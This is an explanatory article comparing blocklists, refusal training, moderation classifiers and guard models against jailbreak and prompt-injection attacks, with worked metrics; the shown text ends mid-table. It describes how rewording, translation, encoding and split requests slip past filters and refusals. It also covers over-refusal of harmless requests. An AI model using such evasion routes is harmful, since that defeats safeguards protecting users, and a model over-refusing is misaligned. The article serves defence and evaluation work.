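# Keyword blocklists, refusal training, moderation APIs and guard models compared as defences against jailbreak prompts

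## What jailbreak prompts are and how a defence against them is scored

A jailbreak prompt is text written to make a language model give harmful help it would otherwise refuse. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes methods ranging from simple role play to automated attacks in which a second language model writes and repeatedly revises the prompt. Four defences are in common use: lists of forbidden words, training the model itself to refuse, hosted moderation classifiers, and separate guard models that check the prompt or the answer. Researchers publish percentages for all four, but these often measure different things.

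### Harmful requests, jailbreak form and prompt injection

Xu and colleagues give a formal definition. An attacker starts with a harmful prompt P that a safety-trained model would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and sends T(P) instead. A judge, often another language model, then compares the answer with P, and the jailbreak has succeeded if the answer fulfils the request in P. The judge is not given T(P), because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Success depends on the answer, so a prompt can be a jailbreak attempt without succeeding.

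A plainly harmful request is P without the disguise. Safety-trained models now refuse nearly all of the well-known ones. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) excluded two standard collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, because undefended models complied with only 0.7% and 2.2% of their prompts, which left little room for a defence to improve the results.

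The disguise can also wrap a harmless request. For example, someone might copy a role-play template from a forum and use it to ask about bread. Whether a defence should flag that prompt depends on the defence's purpose, and test designers have to decide this before they can count errors. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of filters, labels such prompts harmless because it tests for harmful intent. If a designer labelled prompts by their form instead, the same prompt would count as an attack, and flagging it would be scored as correct.

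Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. An application's designer usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's text. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits this joining of untrusted text to instructions from a more trusted party. The injection is direct when the user types it, and indirect when an attacker plants it in a web page or document that the model later takes in. It doesn't have to look harmful; an injected order to forward an email, for example, contains no dangerous content. NIST defines a jailbreak by its purpose, which is to get around restrictions on what the model may output. An attack can be both, since an attacker may inject a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt. People confuse the terms often enough that Willison (2024), a software developer, titled a blog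 post "Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing". A detector's result on injections is therefore poor evidence about its result on harmful requests, and Waibl and colleagues report the two separately.

### Where each defence acts

A keyword blocklist is a fixed list of words or text patterns, and the software blocks any prompt that matches one of them. This check normally runs before the prompt reaches the model, though the same matching can run on the model's answers.

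In refusal training, the developer trains the answering model itself to decline harmful requests, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or its successors. This defence works inside the model while it generates the answer.

A moderation API is a provider-hosted classifier that returns flags, often with scores, for categories of harmful content. An application can send it prompts before they reach the model, answers before they reach the user, or both.

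A guard model is a separate model trained to judge whether a prompt or an answer is safe, and it too can run before or after the answering model. Some guard models are small attack detectors trained to recognise the form of jailbreaks or injections, whatever the request. An ordinary chat model can also serve as a guard if it is instructed to classify prompts.

Products often combine these defences in series, so an attacker has to get past both the filter and the model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of external filters, counts an attack as successful only if the filter allows the prompt or the answer *and* the model's answer is harmful. In the survey's tests, the same detection model always added more delay when checking answers than when checking prompts, because an output filter must wait for the model to finish.

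It also changes the error rates. *TRACE* (2026) scored 18 guard models on prompts, on the working text that a reasoning model writes before it answers, and on final answers. PolyGuard-8B did well on prompts, missing 9.58% of the unsafe ones and flagging 9.11% of the safe ones. YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best balance of the two errors on the other kinds of text, with 13.65% missed and 15.77% wrongly flagged on working text, and 10.60% and 14.76% on final answers. A guard model's detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of text it checked.

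### The measures, on a thousand prompts

Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful jailbreak prompts and 900 harmless prompts to a filter that stands in front of a refusal-trained model. The measures in the literature come from counts like these.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (true positives, TP) | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 (false positives, FP) | 855 (true negatives, TN) | 900 |

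The prompts that pass go on to the model. It refuses 12 of the 20 harmful ones and gives harmful answers to the other 8. It also refuses 18 of the 855 harmless ones.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, true-positive rate) | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 45 ÷ 900 = 5% |
| Precision | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% |
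| F1 | 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate) | 0.71 |
| Pass rate | FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | harmful answers ÷ attack prompts | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| Over-refusal rate | harmless requests the model refuses ÷ harmless requests it receives | 18 ÷ 855 = 2.1% |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) ÷ all prompts | 935 ÷ 1,000 = 93.5% |

Detection rate and FPR each use one row of the first table, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts does not affect them. Precision uses a column, so it does depend on the mix. With 100 harmless prompts instead of 900, the same filter would wrongly flag 5, and its precision would rise from 64% to 94%. Precision is lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer than here. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it also depends on the mix.

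Over-refusal, where the model itself refuses a harmless request, is the counterpart to a filter's false positive, and the user cannot tell the two apart. In the example, the filter and the model together turn away 63 of the 900 harmless requests, or 7%. XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* points out that the unsafe prompts are included because a model could score perfectly on the safe ones by answering everything.

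Accuracy is misleading when most prompts are harmless. A filter that never flags anything would score 90% on these 1,000 prompts, only 3.5 points below the filter that catches four attacks in five. If one prompt in a hundred were harmful, the filter that flags nothing would score 99%.

Some versions of F1 share the weakness. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) report a *weighted* F1 for *GuardrailAgent*, a defence that checks both prompts and answers. They compute one F1 for the harmful class and one for the harmless class, then average them in proportion to class size. On the example, weighted F1 is 0.94 where ordinary F1 is 0.71, and even the filter that flags nothing gets a weighted F1 of 0.85. Their test set has more than 1,400 harmful prompts compared with 1,000 harmless ones, so the harmless class affects the average far less there. Still, "F1" can refer to quite different measures in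 different papers.

Chang and colleagues also report two detection rates for jailbreak prompts. The first is the share of cases in which the defence flags the prompt, and the second is the share in which it flags the prompt or the answer. With one small chat model, the guard model Llama Guard 4 scored 67.6% on the first and 72.0% on the second.

Measuring attack success rate requires deciding which answers are harmful. Another language model usually does this, and not always reliably. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues hand-checked 40 answers that one standard judge had marked as harmful, and only 3 met a stricter test of giving help that someone could act on. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the grading model refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers. The cut-off also matters. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if their judge gave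 the answer 5 on a scale of 1 to 5; a cut-off of 4 would have produced the same rate or a higher one.

### Thresholds and curves

Many moderation APIs and guard models produce a score for each prompt, and the operator picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Say the invented filter scores prompts from 0 to 1, and the counts above came from a threshold of 0.5. Moving the threshold gives different results from the same classifier:

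| Threshold | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Detection rate | FPR | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 92 | 135 | 92% | 15% | 41% | 0.56 | 85.7% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 0.71 | 93.5% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 5 | 40% | 0.6% | 89% | 0.55 | 93.5% |

The last two rows have the same accuracy, but at a threshold of 0.8 the filter misses three times as many attacks. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that changing the threshold alone raised F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, though on a test of only 50 prompts.

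Tehabsim and colleagues describe the usual way to choose a threshold. The operator first picks an acceptable false-positive rate α, then scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 200 harmless prompts and a rate of 5%, ten of them score above the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses "operating point" to mean a classifier's detection and false-positive rates at one fixed threshold.

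Plotting the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. The area under it (AUROC) is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but a detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Tehabsim and colleagues tested detectors that look at a model's internal signals while it processes a prompt. Against one family of attacks on the model Llama-2, one detector had an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4% of the attacks when the threshold was set for an FPR of 5%. Nearly all of that family's scores were just below the threshold, and lowering it enough to raise the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught every attack. With thresholds set for an FPR of 1%, none of the internal detectors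 averaged more than 41.6% detection across twelve attack families, though the best average AUROC was 0.962.

A blocklist has a single detection rate and false positive rate rather than a curve, because a prompt either matches the list or doesn't. Changing those rates requires editing the list. A refusing model also yields a single point, which its developer can shift by further training or by changing the system prompt. Comparing either one with a scoring classifier is awkward because the classifier's owner can pick whichever point on its curve looks best. A fair comparison would first set the classifier's threshold so that it flags the same share of harmless prompts as the blocklist flags or the model refuses, then compare how many attacks each defence stops.

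### Flags on prompts, harm in answers

Even with matched thresholds, filters and refusal training are hard to compare because testers usually score them on different events. They score a filter on whether it flags harmful prompts, and refusal training on whether the model produces something harmful. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* states that "Block rates are not attack success", because a prompt that gets past a filter still has to draw something harmful out of the model. Tehabsim and colleagues likewise caution that their own detection rates measure attack prompts caught, not harmful outputs prevented.

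The number of jailbreak prompts a filter flags can be much larger than the number of harmful answers it prevents. Suppose a model without a filter would give harmful answers to 30 of 100 jailbreak prompts. With a filter that flags 80 of those prompts, it gives 8. The filter prevented 22 harmful answers, and the model would have refused the other 58 flagged prompts anyway.

Wang and colleagues measured both quantities on a real system, which few studies do. They put the first version of Llama Guard in front of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran nine kinds of attack. On average, the filter let through 70.4% of the attack prompts, and the attack success rate of the whole system was 22.7%, compared with 23.7% for the model with no filter. The filter stopped about 30% of the attack prompts but seems to have reduced the success rate by only about one percentage point. This comparison is rough because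 some of the attacks adapted to each defence as they ran.

The same split appears when the model controls a robot or another embodied agent. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) separately reports how often a malicious instruction gets past the filter and how often the agent then does the harm. The second rate is typically lower.

Waibl and colleagues argue that a filter should block anything that could be dangerous, whether or not the jailbreak works. On that view, a filter should be scored on the prompt. They also warn against testing filters with prompts from JailbreakBench or HarmBench, two benchmarks built to test whether a model refuses. Such benchmarks typically use prompts optimised against one particular model, so the filter's score partly depends on which model that was.

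A tester can score a filter and a refusing model on the same scale in two ways, but both have flaws. The first is to run each defence as part of a complete system and compute the attack success rate. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) does this and reports how many points each defence takes off the undefended model's rate. This score measures the filter and model together, so a filter in front of a model that already refuses almost everything will look worthless. The second way is to count a refusal as a flag and give the model its own detection rate. A vague, useless answer to a jailbreak prompt then counts as a miss, although nobody got anything harmful out of it.

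## How each of the four defences decides

A blocklist compares strings, a refusal-trained model writes text, and moderation APIs and guard models classify text. Many of each defence's errors follow from its design, so a reader can predict them without test results.

### Keyword blocklists

Blocklist software first normalises the text by removing differences that shouldn't matter, such as capitalisation and punctuation. It then searches the text for every entry on the list. If it finds one, it blocks the prompt or, in some products, just records the match.

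One chatbot-building service matches whole words only, according to its help page *Denied words*, so a blocklist entry of "crypto" matches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "cryptography". Matching parts of words would catch plurals and compounds missing from the list, but it would also block harmless words that contain a listed one.

An entry can also be a regular expression, a pattern that matches a set of strings. A sample in Microsoft's *Quickstart* for blocklists matches a "b", then "i" or "1", then "a" or "@", then "s" or a dollar sign, so one entry covers eight spellings of "bias". A pattern still covers only the variations its author thought of.

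Some blocklists contain words for harmful or offensive things, while others contain phrases typical of jailbreaks, whatever the prompt asks for. The blocklist in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* has nine regular expressions, which match role-play personas, wording that overrides the model's instructions, and signs of encoded text. Such a list will let through a harmful request made in plain words, and it may block a harmless question about bread written in a role-play template. A list of swear words has little to do with jailbreaks, since a request for help with fraud can be polite.

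Blocklists also cannot separate using a word from mentioning it, because they check only whether a listed string is present. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) illustrate the distinction in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while a sentence about how many letters "bananas" has mentions it. People mention harmful language when they report it, teach about it or argue against it, and a blocklist makes the same decision on their prompts as on prompts that use the same listed string.

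Gligorić and colleagues studied 1,826 pairs of a hateful or false statement and a reply rebutting it. The longest run of text shared by the statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words. A blocklist entry taken from that shared text would block both. An exception for text inside quotation marks wouldn't help much, because people writing informally often leave the marks out, and an attacker could add them. Learned classifiers also have trouble distinguishing a harmful statement from a rebuttal that repeats it, and the language models in the study often got this wrong. But a classifier can learn from the surrounding words, which a blocklist ignores.

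The misses have the same origin. What makes a request harmful is its meaning, and one meaning has a huge number of wordings. Rewording replaces the listed words, translation replaces nearly all the words, and encoding replaces even the letters. The listed string is then gone, but a capable model can often still work out the request. The list's author has to anticipate every version, whereas an attacker needs only one that isn't on the list. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, found that a filter of eight regular expressions stopped a fixed set of jailbreak probes but blocked fewer once a language model had reworded them. (Maiorano calls this filter "refusal", although no model refuses anything.)

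The blocklist's author can respond by adding entries, but a new entry can only add flags, so it may block more harmless prompts as well as catch more attacks. Removing an entry can only reduce both numbers. Neither change alone can catch more attacks while blocking fewer harmless prompts.

Cloud providers now offer word filters alongside their classifiers, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes one in its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*, customers can enter up to 10,000 words or phrases of at most three words each. The service looks for exact matches in prompts and responses, and either blocks the text or only reports the match. AWS suggests using the filter for profanity, offensive content, and the names of competitors or products. Amazon also maintains a profanity list, but this is the only ready-made list on offer,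 according to AWS's *GuardrailManagedWords*, so customers who wanted to stop jailbreaks this way would have to write their own.

Microsoft also allows 10,000 terms per list and accepts regular expressions. A match in the prompt returns an error, and a match in the answer cuts it off. Microsoft's guide describes its configurable content filters as sufficient for most moderation and recommends blocklists for terms specific to a customer's use. According to Google Cloud's *Agent settings*, generation fails if the prompt or the response contains a banned phrase. The same page describes harm-category filters and a separate check for malicious queries. None of these providers presents word matching as its main defence against jailbreaks.

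### Refusal training

A refusal-trained model refuses a prompt because training has made a refusal the likely continuation. It writes the refusal one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as it writes any other text, with no separate step that classifies the prompt. Developers have usually trained this behaviour in three stages, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described for OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

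In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts paired with good answers, including harmful prompts paired with refusals, and trains the model to make those answers more probable.

Next the developer trains a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a single number. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. For a harmful prompt, that would usually be the refusal. Call the prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the other answer y⁻. Training then adjusts the reward model r to minimise the pairwise loss:

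L(r) = −E [ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

Here E is the average over all the comparisons, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would choose y⁺. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other answer's.

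The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model, written π, answers training prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts π to maximise:

J(π) = E [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

π₀ is the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Without the penalty, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to score highly.

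For any single prompt, this objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) ÷ β )

Refusal training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. It can make a harmful answer very unlikely, but any answer that was possible before training remains possible.

Suppose π₀ would comply with some harmful request nine times for every refusal, and the reward model scores refusing higher by 5β. Training then divides the odds of complying by e⁵, about 148, and the model complies about 6% of the time. If refusing scored higher by only β, the odds would fall by a factor of 2.7, and the model would comply 77% of the time. Real training only approximates this solution, and only for prompts like the ones it trained on. Even so, the formula suggests that an attacker could look for a prompt that might raise π₀'s odds of complying, or one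 for which training never taught a strong preference for refusing.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) describes two causes of failure that correspond loosely to these. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text fluently, follow instructions and avoid harm. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an ordinary-looking instruction or breaking off a natural continuation. The model may then comply even though it has the information to recognise the request as harmful.

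The other cause is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend beyond its safety training. Pretraining text covers far more languages, formats and encodings than the safety examples do. The objective above is an average over training prompts, so it does not directly constrain behaviour on other prompts. A model may understand a request in a rare language but have learned little about refusing such requests. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also describes gaps in the languages that safety data cover, and Wang and colleagues cite research that found weaker safety behaviour in languages with little training text, such as Zulu.

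Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not by itself remove either cause, and that a safety mechanism should be as sophisticated as the model it protects. Their argument also applies to filters, because a filter can't recognise a request that only the answering model can decode.

The same training causes over-refusal. The comparisons reward refusing requests about violence or drugs, but some harmless requests contain the same words. A model that has learned to treat those words as a cue to refuse may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen program. The safe prompts in XSTest contain such words on purpose.

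Refusals also depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so later training can weaken them. Peng and colleagues cite a finding that fine-tuning a safety-trained model can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change an external filter. An operator who can't retrain a model can still add a refusal instruction to its system prompt. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tests one such instruction, a "self-reminder" to refuse harmful requests regardless of framing, persona or encoding.

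Human comparisons are slow to collect, and they record which answer someone preferred but not the rule behind the choice. Several later methods write the rule down. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave a model a short list of principles and had it criticise and revise its own answers. A model also replaced the human labellers in judging which of two answers was less harmful, an approach called AI feedback. The reinforcement learning stage stays much the same, but the preferences now come from a model's interpretation of the written principles.

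In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI broke the desired behaviour into small statements that are true or false of an answer, for example that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model checks the statements, and a weighted sum of the results goes into the reward. The developer can then penalise needless refusals directly, instead of relying on the human comparisons to include enough of them.

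A third method, *Deliberative Alignment*, trains the model to reason about the safety policy before it answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), also at OpenAI, generated training examples in which the model's working text discusses the relevant safety rules. They trained a model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it had to learn them, and then applied reinforcement learning using a judge model that had access to the rules. The method should help most with mismatched generalisation, because the model can work out what a disguised request means before deciding whether to answer. However, the model that reads the attacker's text still makes the decision, and that text can influence its reasoning too.

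### Moderation APIs

OpenAI's current moderation service grew out of a classifier that Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They replaced the last layer of a small GPT model with eight small networks, one for each category of harm: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence. A single pass through the model gives eight scores, and an application can compare each score with a separate threshold.

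An application that blocks a text when any category exceeds its threshold will block every harmless prompt that at least one category wrongly flags. Suppose each of the eight categories wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. The application then blocks 1% of harmless prompts if the errors all fall on the same prompts, and 8% if they never overlap. Adding a category can help the classifier catch more, but it can't lower the false-positive rate, just as adding an entry to a blocklist can't.

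Unlike a blocklist, a classifier can learn to take context into account. Markov and colleagues' labelling rules accept hate speech quoted in order to comment on it, as well as medical and educational material about sex. One of the paper's training examples is a warning that threatening to kill immigrants will get you thrown in jail. It is labelled as not hateful, although it shares most of its important words with a threat.

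It is less clear how well the classifier learned this. Markov and colleagues removed tokens from their training texts one at a time for as long as the score stayed at 0.8 or above. The average text shrank from 722.3 characters to 15.9, so a few words were often enough to keep the score high. They estimated that about 97% of the remaining key tokens were unsafe, which suggests that the classifier had mostly learned sensible cues. It had also learned some misleading ones. An early version predicted hate for the phrase "all immigrants" alone, probably because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. The "#" symbol also raised the hate score, apparently because many of the hateful examples were tweets.

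Because the model falls between a word list and a reader, it may still give high scores to harmless texts containing words strongly associated with harmful content, and low scores to harmful texts with unusual spellings. Markov and colleagues acknowledged that it was weak on typos and adversarial inputs. Only about 5% of their training samples were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously tested the model in those languages.

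The classifier was trained to detect harmful content, which is rare in ordinary use. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% contained self-harm and 0.017% contained hateful threats, so labelling random traffic would have produced very few examples. OpenAI therefore gave its labellers a mixture of random texts, texts that the current model scored highly, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This fitted the classifier to the content of OpenAI's traffic, but did not train it to recognise jailbreak techniques.

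OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) documents the current model, which accepts images as well as text. The model has 13 categories, several of them subdivisions of the older ones. Two newer categories cover advice on committing illicit acts, which jailbreak prompts often ask for. None of the 13 specifically covers jailbreaks or prompt injection.

The service returns an overall flag and, for each category, a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for the model's confidence that the text belongs in that category. In its usage guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. It also warns that model updates may require developers to recalibrate their thresholds. Developers can request scores for the prompt and the answer along with the answer itself. The model still generates as usual, so the application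 has to check the scores before showing anything to the user. OpenAI notes that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful subject, so the use–mention problem also affects outputs.

Other services score different things. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety returns a severity level for each category, while Google Cloud blocks content according to the probability that it is harmful. Content can score high on one measure and low on the other, as when a message is clearly an insult but a mild one, or might be a bomb recipe but probably isn't. Two operators who both choose a "medium" setting may therefore block quite different material.

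A moderation classifier can let a jailbreak prompt through while working as designed. Its scores estimate whether the submitted text belongs in a harm category, and that text is the disguised prompt T(P), not the harmful request P behind it. If the disguise leaves nothing that resembles violence, hate or illicit advice, low scores may describe the wording accurately. The harm appears only when the answering model works out the request and fulfils it. An attacker can also spread a request over several messages, none of which would score high alone.

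Checking the model's answer helps because any harmful advice has to appear there in some form. The check fails when the answer is encoded or when the advice looks harmless without the question.

### Guard models

Meta published the first Llama Guard in December 2023, partly in response to the limits of moderation APIs. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) objected that these APIs enforced one fixed policy and did not distinguish between what a user asks and what a model answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model to classify text by following written instructions.

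Each request to the guard starts with an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's. A numbered list of harm categories follows, with descriptions of what is and isn't acceptable in each. The conversation and the required output format come last. The guard replies with "safe" or "unsafe", and if the reply is "unsafe", a second line lists the categories the text violates.

Each of the two possible verdicts is a single token. The guard is still a language model, so it assigns a probability to every possible first token, and the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score:

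s = P( first token = "unsafe" | task, categories, conversation )

The operator can set a threshold on s, as with a moderation score. An operator who reads only the text of the verdict accepts whatever threshold the model's training produced.

Inan and colleagues use an example to show why classifying prompts and classifying answers should be separate tasks. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe but the answer is not, so a single verdict on the whole exchange would be wrong about one of them.

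Meta's in-house red team, staff who test models by attacking them, labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Inan and colleagues trained the guard on three quarters of these. They altered some examples so that the guard would learn to apply the list of categories it was given. In some, they deleted categories that the text didn't violate and kept the label. In others, they deleted every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe". Whether the guard labels a text unsafe can therefore depend on the list. An operator can change the policy without retraining the guard, and can add two to four examples per category to make the policy clearer.

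The guard is supposed to pass anything outside the list, so a badly written list causes misses that changing the threshold can't fix. The guard also depends on what its underlying model knows. Inan and colleagues warn that it may misjudge matters its training data doesn't cover, and that they can't promise good results in languages other than English. They add that the guard, being a language model, may be open to prompt injection. A blocklist isn't open to prompt injection because it doesn't follow instructions.

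More recent guards keep the basic layout but let the operator control more of it. Artificial Analysis produced the comparison *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guards were among those tested. It includes the prompts used for several of the guards. For its Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard, NVIDIA supplies a fixed list of 23 categories, from violence and malware to copyright and unauthorised advice. A prompt that one guard correctly classifies as unsafe may therefore fit no category on another guard's list.

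OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a good example of a current guard model. It has no default policy. The operator writes one, with definitions, rules and examples, and puts it in the system prompt. The guard then reasons about how the policy applies before it gives a label. Artificial Analysis's policy separates requests for harmful help from "benign mention", which covers sensitive topics raised for education, news, fiction or prevention. A written rule can make this distinction where a blocklist can't, although the guard still has to apply the rule correctly. The policy also forbids the guard from following instructions inside the message it is classifying, as a precaution against injection.

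Writing out the reasoning before the verdict may help a guard model classify indirect requests and harmless uses of alarming words correctly, but it takes longer. It also makes the score less useful, because the probability of the verdict tends to be close to 0 or 1 after the reasoning, which leaves the operator little to adjust. Artificial Analysis converted every guard's output into a safe or unsafe label, so its results give each guard a single detection rate and false-positive rate. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 can run with or without the reasoning, so an operator can turn it off when speed matters more.

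Alibaba's Qwen3Guard offers a coarser threshold. It classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether to flag controversial text. Strict mode flags both controversial and unsafe text, while loose mode flags only unsafe text.

A guard model's written reasoning may not reliably explain its decision. *AprielGuard* (2025), which describes a guard model from the software company ServiceNow, recommends the explanations for audits and user trust. But the model's developers produced the training explanations by asking another language model to explain the known label, using a prompt template chosen for that label. A guard trained on such examples learns to write a plausible case for a verdict, which may not be why it reached that verdict. Wang and colleagues also caution that explanations can add reasoning errors and new openings for attack.

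Artificial Analysis also tested two of OpenAI's open-weight chat models as guards, using a short classification prompt and no special training. Google Cloud's check for malicious queries similarly sends an extra prompt to a language model, asking it to judge whether the user's message is malicious. The operator can customise the instructions and set a minimum length, below which the service treats every message as safe. Google says short messages are ambiguous and easily misclassified, so the minimum length reduces false positives but lets some malicious messages through.

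### Attack detectors

Attack detectors classify a prompt by its form rather than by what it asks for. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2 is a typical example. *AprielGuard* describes the larger version as a multilingual classifier with 86 million parameters, about one eightieth the size of the first Llama Guard. It labels a prompt as benign or malicious, without using a policy or a list of categories. Its training covers prompt injections as well as jailbreaks.

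*AprielGuard* treats harmful content and adversarial form as separate properties, which gives four kinds of prompt. A content guard and an attack detector that both worked perfectly would still disagree about two of them:

| Prompt | Content guard | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request, plain wording | pass | pass |
| Harmful request, plain wording | flag | pass |
| Harmless request in jailbreak form | pass | flag |
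| Harmful request in jailbreak form | flag | flag |

An attack detector will score poorly on a test set of plain harmful requests and will seem to flag too much on a set of harmless prompts in jailbreak form. In both cases it may be working as its developer intended, by flagging the jailbreak form rather than the harm. Such a detector makes more sense in front of a refusal-trained model, which can handle the plain requests itself.

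Detectors learn from known attacks, so they may miss a new technique that doesn't resemble anything in their training data. Prompt Guard 2 handles only 512 tokens at a time. To test it on longer texts, ServiceNow's developers split them into overlapping pieces and used the highest score. Each extra piece is another chance for a false positive, so this method is more likely to flag a long harmless document than a short one.

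Some detectors use much simpler signals. Early ones measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Wang and colleagues note that this works only against attacks that add unreadable strings, because fluent attacks look normal. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tests a "perplexity filter" that uses a hand-written score instead of perplexity. It counts special characters, signs of encoding, non-Latin letters and mixed languages, and blocks prompts that score above 20. Prompts in Arabic or Japanese therefore start closer to the threshold than prompts in English, regardless of their content.

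AprielGuard uses one model of 8 billion parameters to detect both unsafe content and attacks, and returns a separate verdict for each. In a conversation, it judges the safety of the assistant's responses and looks for attacks in the user's messages. The model may confuse the two, because about 77% of the adversarial examples in ServiceNow's training data were also unsafe, compared with about 25% of the rest. ServiceNow included some 21,000 safe examples in adversarial form, which should teach the difference. But with these proportions, a model can still learn to treat the form of a jailbreak as evidence of harmful content, and it would then flag harmless prompts in that form as both unsafe and adversarial.

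## Experiments that compare word matching, refusals, moderation APIs and guard models

*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, comes closest to testing all four defences on the same prompts. It tested 15 defences on a main set of 1,844 harmful and 9,543 harmless prompts, then on a new-source set of 376 harmful and 10,327 harmless prompts from other collections.

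None of the 15 is a hand-written blocklist. The closest is a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote. Its only inputs were the individual words and punctuation marks in a prompt, so it resembles a word list whose words were selected through training. It can also combine words, so that "kill" might count against a prompt only when certain other words appear too. A hand-written list would probably do worse, because its author couldn't check each word against thousands of labelled prompts.

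To measure refusals, the IBM team sent the prompts to Vicuna-13b, an open chat model from 2023, and counted how often it declined. They also tested two hosted services, OpenAI's text-moderation-007 and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. They used Azure's jailbreak endpoint, which detects attacks rather than classifying content by type of harm. The guard models include Meta's Llama Guard 2 and IBM's own Granite Guardian 3.0. All of these are now old, and OpenAI, Meta and IBM have each released successors, so the results are more informative about kinds of defence than about current products.

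### Detection rates and false positives

The paper's summary tables give recall (the detection rate) and precision, but not the FPR. A reader can recover it from those two numbers and the size of the set. Take Llama Guard 2 on the main set:

1. Recall was 0.733, so it caught 0.733 × 1,844 = 1,352 harmful prompts.
2. Precision was 0.946, so it flagged 1,352 ÷ 0.946 = 1,429 prompts in all.
3. The remaining 77 were harmless, and 77 ÷ 9,543 = 0.8%.

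As a formula, FPR = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × (harmful prompts ÷ harmless prompts). Applying it to every defence gives this table:

| Defence | How it decides | Main set: detection | Main set: FPR | New sources: detection | New sources: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | single words | 61.8% | 0.06% | 39.6% | 0.02% |
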